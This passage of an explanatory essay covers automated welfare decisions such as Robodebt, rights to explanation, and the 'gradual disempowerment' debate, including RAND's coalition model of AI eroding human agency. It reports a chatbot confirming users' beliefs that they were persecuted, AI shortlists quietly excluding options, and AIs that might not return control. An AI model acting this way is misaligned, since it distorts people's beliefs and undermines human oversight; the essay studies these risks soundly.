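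The comparison was also uneven, because no version described the problems of human officials. If participants had read that caseworkers often give no reasons and take months to answer appeals, they might have felt a similar loss of control. Wuttke and colleagues conclude that even the best uses of AI in government inherently reduce people's sense of control, but the experiment can't establish this. It better supports the narrower claim that people care about being able to understand and challenge AI decisions, even when they know AI has benefits.

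### Do people prefer human decisions?

Other experiments suggest that how fair people think an automated decision is depends on the kind of decision. Min Kyung Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people to judge decisions made by a manager or an algorithm. They thought the two were about equally fair for tasks that seemed mechanical, such as scheduling shifts, but thought the algorithm was less fair for tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring. A 2022 review of such research by Christopher Starke and colleagues also found that results varied with the context.

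Most of this research, like the UK experiment, relies on imagined situations. A better test would randomly assign real, low-risk claims to officials or software, give everyone the same right to a human appeal, and compare errors, waiting times, successful appeals and how fairly people felt they were treated. Researchers would need to report the results separately for people whose claims were denied, because a system that approves more claims will probably seem fairer whether officials or software make the decisions.

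The Robodebt example suggests that it could be a mistake to expect people to accept a machine's benefit calculation just because the task looks mechanical. Deciding whether a yearly figure showed what someone earned in a particular fortnight required judgement, even though the division itself was mechanical.

### Does AI undermine institutions themselves?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI harms institutions as well as the people it makes decisions about. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, rather than a particular court or hospital. They argue that institutions survive because people believe in their purpose and competence, and because the people who work in them gradually adapt the rules by cooperating and disagreeing.

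Law professors Hartzog and Silbey think AI interferes with civic institutions in three ways. People hand skilled work to AI, so the institution loses expertise. Automated choices remove the points at which somebody would have stopped to think or object, so the rules no longer adapt to new circumstances. And people deal with one another less, so they lose the trust and common purpose that make honest disagreement possible. Hartzog and Silbey believe the design of current AI causes these effects, whatever its users intend, and they call AI "a death sentence for civic institutions".

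Robodebt supports the second part of the argument well. An officer who phoned claimants would have repeatedly heard the same complaint about averaging and could have told a manager. But it supports the conclusion less well, because many people did object. Frontline staff, government lawyers and tribunal members all raised the problem, and senior officials ignored or concealed it because they wanted the savings.

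Human bureaucracies are also opaque, slow and inconsistent. The Polish counsellors chose answers from a list that unemployed people could not see, and two counsellors might have entered different answers for the same person. Claimants cannot inspect an official's prejudices, but an auditor can check how a program decides by running it on thousands of test cases. The royal commission, quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, said that automation can make decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent when done well. Jotwell's review of the debate notes that public trust in institutions has been falling year after year, so AI is unlikely to be the only thing weakening them.

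This reply is right that a fair comparison must use real officials rather than ideal ones, but it omits one advantage of inconsistency. If one caseworker in 20 misunderstands seasonal work, about 5% of seasonal workers get a wrong decision, and another caseworker may correct it on review. If the office's only formula handles seasonal work incorrectly, all seasonal workers get a wrong decision, and running the formula again will not help. However, the office can correct a formula for everybody in a day, while retraining caseworkers could take months.

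The two sides disagree about whether better rules and design could prevent the damage. In the abstract of *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, a response to Hartzog and Silbey, law professor Andrew Perlman points out that they treat the damage as built into the technology. Their case is largely theoretical, and one well-run automated service with good appeals would count against its strongest form. The weaker claim, that automation tends to remove useful opportunities to object unless someone deliberately preserves them, is much easier to defend.

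### Rights to an explanation

People can hardly challenge a decision without knowing how the authority reached it. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* makes this point about the debt letters, which gave people no way to tell whether a debt was wrong. The woman in the example would have seen the mistake immediately if her letter had included one more sentence: "We assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight from January to June."

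Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a fully automated decision, the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests.

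Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people require an organisation that used an AI system in a decision about them to explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as those used for public benefits, and can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

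The Article 86 right does not apply where other EU law already provides it, and EU or national law can make exceptions. It also depends on the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, so people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Averaging is such a rule, so a European version of Robodebt might fall outside Article 86. The GDPR has no similar exception for such software.

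An explanation is also only the first step in a challenge. The woman would still need time to find her payslips, or an official willing to get the records from her employer. The department would have to stop collecting the money while she disputed the debt, and a reviewer would need the power to cancel it. As with laws that require human oversight, her right to challenge the debt would be of little use without the means to exercise it.

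The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations of automated decisions, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed publishing the tribunal's important social security decisions, which would let people learn from earlier appeals, and creating a body to audit automated systems. An auditor could find a faulty formula before anyone appealed, which would especially help people who never open the letter telling them of a decision.

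An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that Australia still had neither the legal framework nor the audit body. It also described newer automated assessments in which a reviewer who finds a problem can only order another assessment by the same system. If this is accurate, an appeal can correct mistakes in the information but not in the formula. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who had ruled against averaging, is more positive about the reforms. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individuals better and may help with faults that affect many people at once, though nobody has tested this. He thinks they do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such systems.

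## How small delegations add up to a loss that is hard to reverse

Senior officials chose to run Robodebt, so a court ruling and a change of policy could end it. People can also lose control without anyone choosing it, through a long series of delegations that each make sense. A benefits office might let software read payslips, then estimate incomes, then decide awards, then answer appeals. Each step saves time, but after the last one the office may be unable to run without software that nobody there understands. Researchers use the term *gradual disempowerment* for the same process across a whole society, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as they hand work and decisions to AI, without any AI seizing power.

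### Why taking a task back gets more expensive

Suppose software that estimates incomes saves the office €200,000 a year. In the first year, several caseworkers still know how to do the job, and going back to manual work would cost €100,000. Ten years later those caseworkers have left, the written guidance is out of date, and going back would cost €2 million. If the office plans five years ahead, taking the task back is worthwhile only if

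yearly harm from the software > yearly saving + (cost of going back ÷ 5).

In the first year the threshold is €220,000 of harm (200,000 + 20,000). Ten years later it is €600,000 (200,000 + 400,000). The office has reason to tolerate almost three times as much harm, although nobody decided that it should. An office that ignores the harm to claimants will wait even longer.

Competition has the same effect. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes the process in *Gradual disempowerment*. A financial firm whose AI trades better than people makes more money, so its rivals copy it. Nobody feels disempowered at this stage, because the firms that adopt AI succeed. Later, if a board overrules its AI, the share price may fall because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials may not understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them. Keeping staff who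 can work unaided gives a firm higher costs than its rivals, so it may let them go even if every firm would prefer the industry as a whole to keep some.

Economists have modelled how this loss could reach a tipping point. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn also add to the shared knowledge. AI that gives good personal advice weakens their reason to learn, so the shared knowledge shrinks. The Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), reports that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model skill and delegation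 together and also find a critical threshold, beyond which dependency becomes irreversible.

Both models show that the worry is coherent, but they don't measure how close any profession is to a threshold. Park and colleagues assume that people forget what they do not practise. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that human learning is what sustains shared knowledge, so their result would be weaker if AI systems also added knowledge that people could use.

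### Why institutions might stop serving people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues coined the term "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Governments rely on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies rely on workers, so people who are treated badly enough can stop cooperating. If AI does the work instead, institutions lose this reason to serve people. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less reason to represent its citizens.

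The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the argument but doubts that taxes are so important. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he puts more weight on people's ability to strike or rebel, which also weakens when machines can replace them.

The argument does not require AI systems to disobey anyone. It does require several other things to be true:

| Premise | What would count against it |
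|---|---|
| Large institutions roughly serve human interests today | They already serve only a few people |
| They do so partly because they depend on human work and thought | They treat people well even when they do not need their work |
| AI will outcompete people in most important roles | Some important roles continue to require people |
| Institutions run by AI will pursue goals that drift away from what is good for people | Laws, voters or owners keep those goals in line |
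| Failures in one area spread to others | A healthy government can correct a failing economy |
| The loss can become permanent | People keep a realistic way to reverse it |

Pensioners are partial evidence against the claim that institutions serve people because they need people's work. Governments spend heavily on pensioners although most no longer work, which suggests that votes, laws and family loyalty can protect people who have no economic leverage. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and would object if the state abandoned their parents. If the state needed nobody's work, no group would have economic leverage to use on behalf of the others.

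### Counting who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), proposes a way to measure such a loss while it is happening. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

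Suppose five officials decide by majority vote how the benefits office estimates income. Any three can settle the matter, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. The office then replaces the officials with AI systems one at a time:

| AI members out of five | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
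| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, replacing one person with an AI gives AI only a fifth of the seats but removes six of the ten possible three-person majorities. With two AI members, the three remaining people can decide a matter by themselves only if they all agree. With three, the AIs can decide every matter by themselves, and the two remaining people need an AI's vote to decide anything.

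The table assumes that every member votes independently, which may be wrong for AI. If two members run the same model and always vote alike, they need only one of the three people to vote with them. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, the AIs' choice wins seven times in eight, because it loses only when all three people oppose it. Two people could have the same influence, but they would have to agree to vote together.

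Adding AI members is one of three pathways in the RAND model. The second is removing people. If the office cuts the committee from five officials to three, any two of them can settle a decision, so fewer people need to agree, though every coalition is still human. The third is *agenda control*, in which AI shapes the options that reach the people who decide.

Moon and Boudreaux define the end state as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. On the committee, that coalition could be one AI, one official, or, if decisions require unanimity, all the members. It therefore matters both who belongs to the coalition and how large it is.

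Finding the coalitions may be the hardest part in practice, because few organisations settle everything by a vote. The income formula might depend on the software supplier, a budget set by the ministry and a manager who never attends the meeting. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whose agreement is enough.

### How choosing the options escapes the count

Through agenda control, an AI system can limit what the five officials choose even when all ten coalitions are entirely human. Suppose there are 20 ways of estimating income, but an AI system reads the proposals and sends the officials a shortlist of three. If the shortlist leaves out the method that uses twelve months of payslips, no coalition can choose that method, whatever its size. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three pathways, because people would not know about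 the options the AI had excluded.

Even an AI that leaves nothing out can sometimes determine the result by choosing the order of votes. Suppose the officials rank three methods, based on one month of wages, three months or twelve:

| Officials | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One month | Three months | Twelve months |
| Two | Three months | Twelve months | One month |
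| One | Twelve months | One month | Three months |

One month beats three months by three votes to two, three months beats twelve by four to one, and twelve months beats one by three to two. If the first vote is between one month and three, one month wins and then loses to twelve. If the first vote is between three months and twelve, three wins and then loses to one. If the first vote is between twelve months and one, twelve wins and then loses to three. The same five people, voting honestly, can produce any of the three results, depending on which pair they vote on first.

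The order doesn't matter if one method would beat each of the others. Human chairs and civil servants have always had some power over the agenda, too. But one AI system could prepare the options for thousands of committees, and it would then leave out the same options everywhere.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Individuals also delegate decisions that depend on their own values. Sharma and colleagues studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers had also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

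They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that, in a particular situation, her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above the forest, against her own values. She might also ask it to write her public comment and get one that doesn't express her view.

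Transcripts rarely show what people truly value, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They used Claude models to filter the conversations and rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What they looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or to distort actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
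| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about society and culture, or about health | About 5% each |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |
| Signs that someone had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had actually taken actions against their values | 0.018% |

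The figures for personal topics look so much higher partly because they include moderate cases, but the contrast with software development is still large. Some users repeatedly asked the chatbot to confirm that people were persecuting them, and it did. Others sent partners or relatives messages the AI had written, then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Usually, the users themselves had asked for the confirmation or the messages.

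Rare problems can affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day. The estimates are rough. More than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted following the advice but never told Claude.

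Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the increase was spread over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, people may have sent fewer ordinary complaints, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. The data are not enough to separate these possible causes.

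Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was also above average where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. So people disliked the harm they noticed, and a company that trains its chatbot to win approval could reward harm they do not notice. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, choosing the answers the model scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

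The study found that some people willingly hand over personal decisions and like the result at first, which supports one part of the gradual disempowerment argument. It did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it cannot show whether they could take those decisions back.

### Which lost skills matter

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values. By this standard, forgetting how to format a letter is not disempowering, but someone who has let a chatbot write every difficult message for years may no longer be able to work out what she wants to say to her sister.

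This test is sensible for a single conversation but too narrow for a whole society. If nobody at a shipping company can navigate without GPS, the company has to accept whatever terms the supplier offers, even if no single navigator is any less able to act on her values. Some skills are valuable mainly because they let people refuse, and people don't notice they have lost these skills until they want to refuse.

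### Delegation that gives people more control

The most direct objection is that delegation often increases agency. A person who hires a lawyer gives up many small decisions and is more likely to get what she wants. Boudreaux says that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, goes further and argues that refusing to hand control to well-designed AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. By this argument, people have more control over what happens if an AI system pursues their goals better than they can.

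The number of decisions people make is a poor measure of their agency. Someone who hires a lawyer keeps her agency because she can choose the goal, understand roughly what the lawyer is doing and hire a different one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions but can still change the objectives and the rules. Delegation becomes a problem when they lose the ability to make those changes, and competition can cause this even when they would like to keep it. For example, an investor who insists on approving every trade may lose to one who does not.

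Earlier technologies took over a great deal of work, and people generally became richer and lived longer, which seems to support the optimists. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those machines left plenty of work that only people could do. Looms replaced weavers, but factories, armies and governments still needed human labor and judgment. AI would break the pattern only if it could replace people in nearly every important role at once. If people remain essential in some of those roles, the historical record is a better guide than the theory.

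### Were people ever in control?

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen questions whether humans were ever in control. He points out that one person has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies seldom unite in this way because their members do not collude enough to exploit anyone. He expects the same of AI. He thinks that Chinese and American systems are unlikely to collude, that people will own many competing systems, and that checks and balances will last.

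Mowshowitz replies that the argument never involved collusion, because people lose control even when AIs are rivals if every company and government gets better results by letting its AI act freely. In his view, people have never been jointly in charge, but their choices have shaped events because institutions that failed them badly enough eventually broke down or changed. Competition among AIs would not keep that pressure on institutions, just as competition among people does not protect monkeys.

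This is a good answer to the point about collusion. Cowen's question about the past is harder to dismiss, because its answer affects how much people have to lose. Wars and pollution show that institutions often fail people even while depending on them. Someone who thinks institutions have mainly served a small elite should expect AI to change less for everyone else. That change could still be harmful, because institutions that already treat people badly could treat them worse once they no longer need them.

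### Whether legal authority is enough

For now, people hold all the important legal powers. They own the companies, pass the laws and can order a system switched off. The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the people who run the leading states and AI companies would keep this power unless AI systems worked against them. They would have AI advisers to warn them, only a few dozen of them would need to coordinate, and they would have time to respond to a gradual problem. It also argues that a few people are far more likely to end up with most of the power than everyone is to lose it. That would still be a severe loss of agency for everyone else.

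Legal authority can outlast real power. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made this point in an interview with Robert Wiblin by asking how kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. The example shows that a title by itself protects very little, but the comparison is imperfect. English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and an invading army helped drive out James II in 1688. The kings' power also went to other people rather than to automated systems.

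In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes how the same thing could happen to voters. Institutions keep moving their experts from long-term planning to the latest crisis, and rely more on AI to make up for it. Elections continue, but the institutions no longer have anyone who can challenge the AI's recommendations, and rebuilding that expertise costs more than any of them will pay. In Sahoo's simulation, ordinary safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast.

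Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to get their power back. The AIs in control might not return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions could be too costly and complex. Only the first reason requires AI systems that can refuse an order. The other two could apply even to software that follows every order, and the benefits office facing a €2 million bill is already a small example.

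The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks such accounts leave out resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. It argues that people who see their influence shrinking will organise, vote and protest, so events could take a different course or reverse. Recent history provides some support. Poland abolished its profiling of unemployed people, Australia ended Robodebt, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested. But all three reversals came within about five years of the original change, when many people still remembered the alternative, so they are weaker evidence about what people could undo after a generation. Mowshowitz also warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years, and that some steps may be irreversible well before the harm is obvious.

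So this objection holds as long as people can both use their authority and manage without the system they want to remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

### Agency audits and minimum numbers of people

Before releasing a model, AI companies commonly test whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They do not usually test how it will affect human decision-making when organisations adopt it. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that RAND was developing *agency audits* to assess this. An audit might track how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

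Tracking these figures over several years is a good idea, because no single step looks alarming. But override rates alone are a poor measure of control, so an auditor would also have to check a sample of decisions. To detect agenda control, the auditor could ask a few officials to draw up their own options without AI, then see which of those options the AI's shortlist left out.

Moon and Boudreaux also suggest minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, such as those in government, the military and critical infrastructure. A rule that only sets the number of people could add reviewers who approve everything. If every decisive coalition must include a person, people can veto a new decision but may be unable to undo an old one. To guarantee that people can undo decisions, the rule must allow at least one decisive coalition made up entirely of people, which requires at least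 three human seats on the five-member committee. A less demanding option would be to let AI members vote on routine matters but reserve votes on what the AI is allowed to do for people.

Mowshowitz doubts that such rules would survive competition, because they would be expensive, countries without them would gain an advantage, and some people would act as fronts for an AI. Competition is a serious problem for trading firms and armies, whose rivals can exploit any delay. It matters much less for courts, elections and benefits offices. A benefits office, for example, won't lose its claimants to a competitor because its decisions are a little slower.

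RAND's most direct recommendation on reversibility is to assess whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. The benefits office could find out by switching off its software for 500 claims a year. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to decide a claim by hand and two minutes to check the software's answer, the exercise adds 150 hours of work a year. Sahoo argues that societies should accept this kind of inefficiency and protect its funding, because managers looking for savings will always be tempted to cut it. If deciding a claim by hand takes 40 minutes a few years later, or produces many more errors, the office will know that it is losing expertise early enough for the staff who still have it to teach the others.
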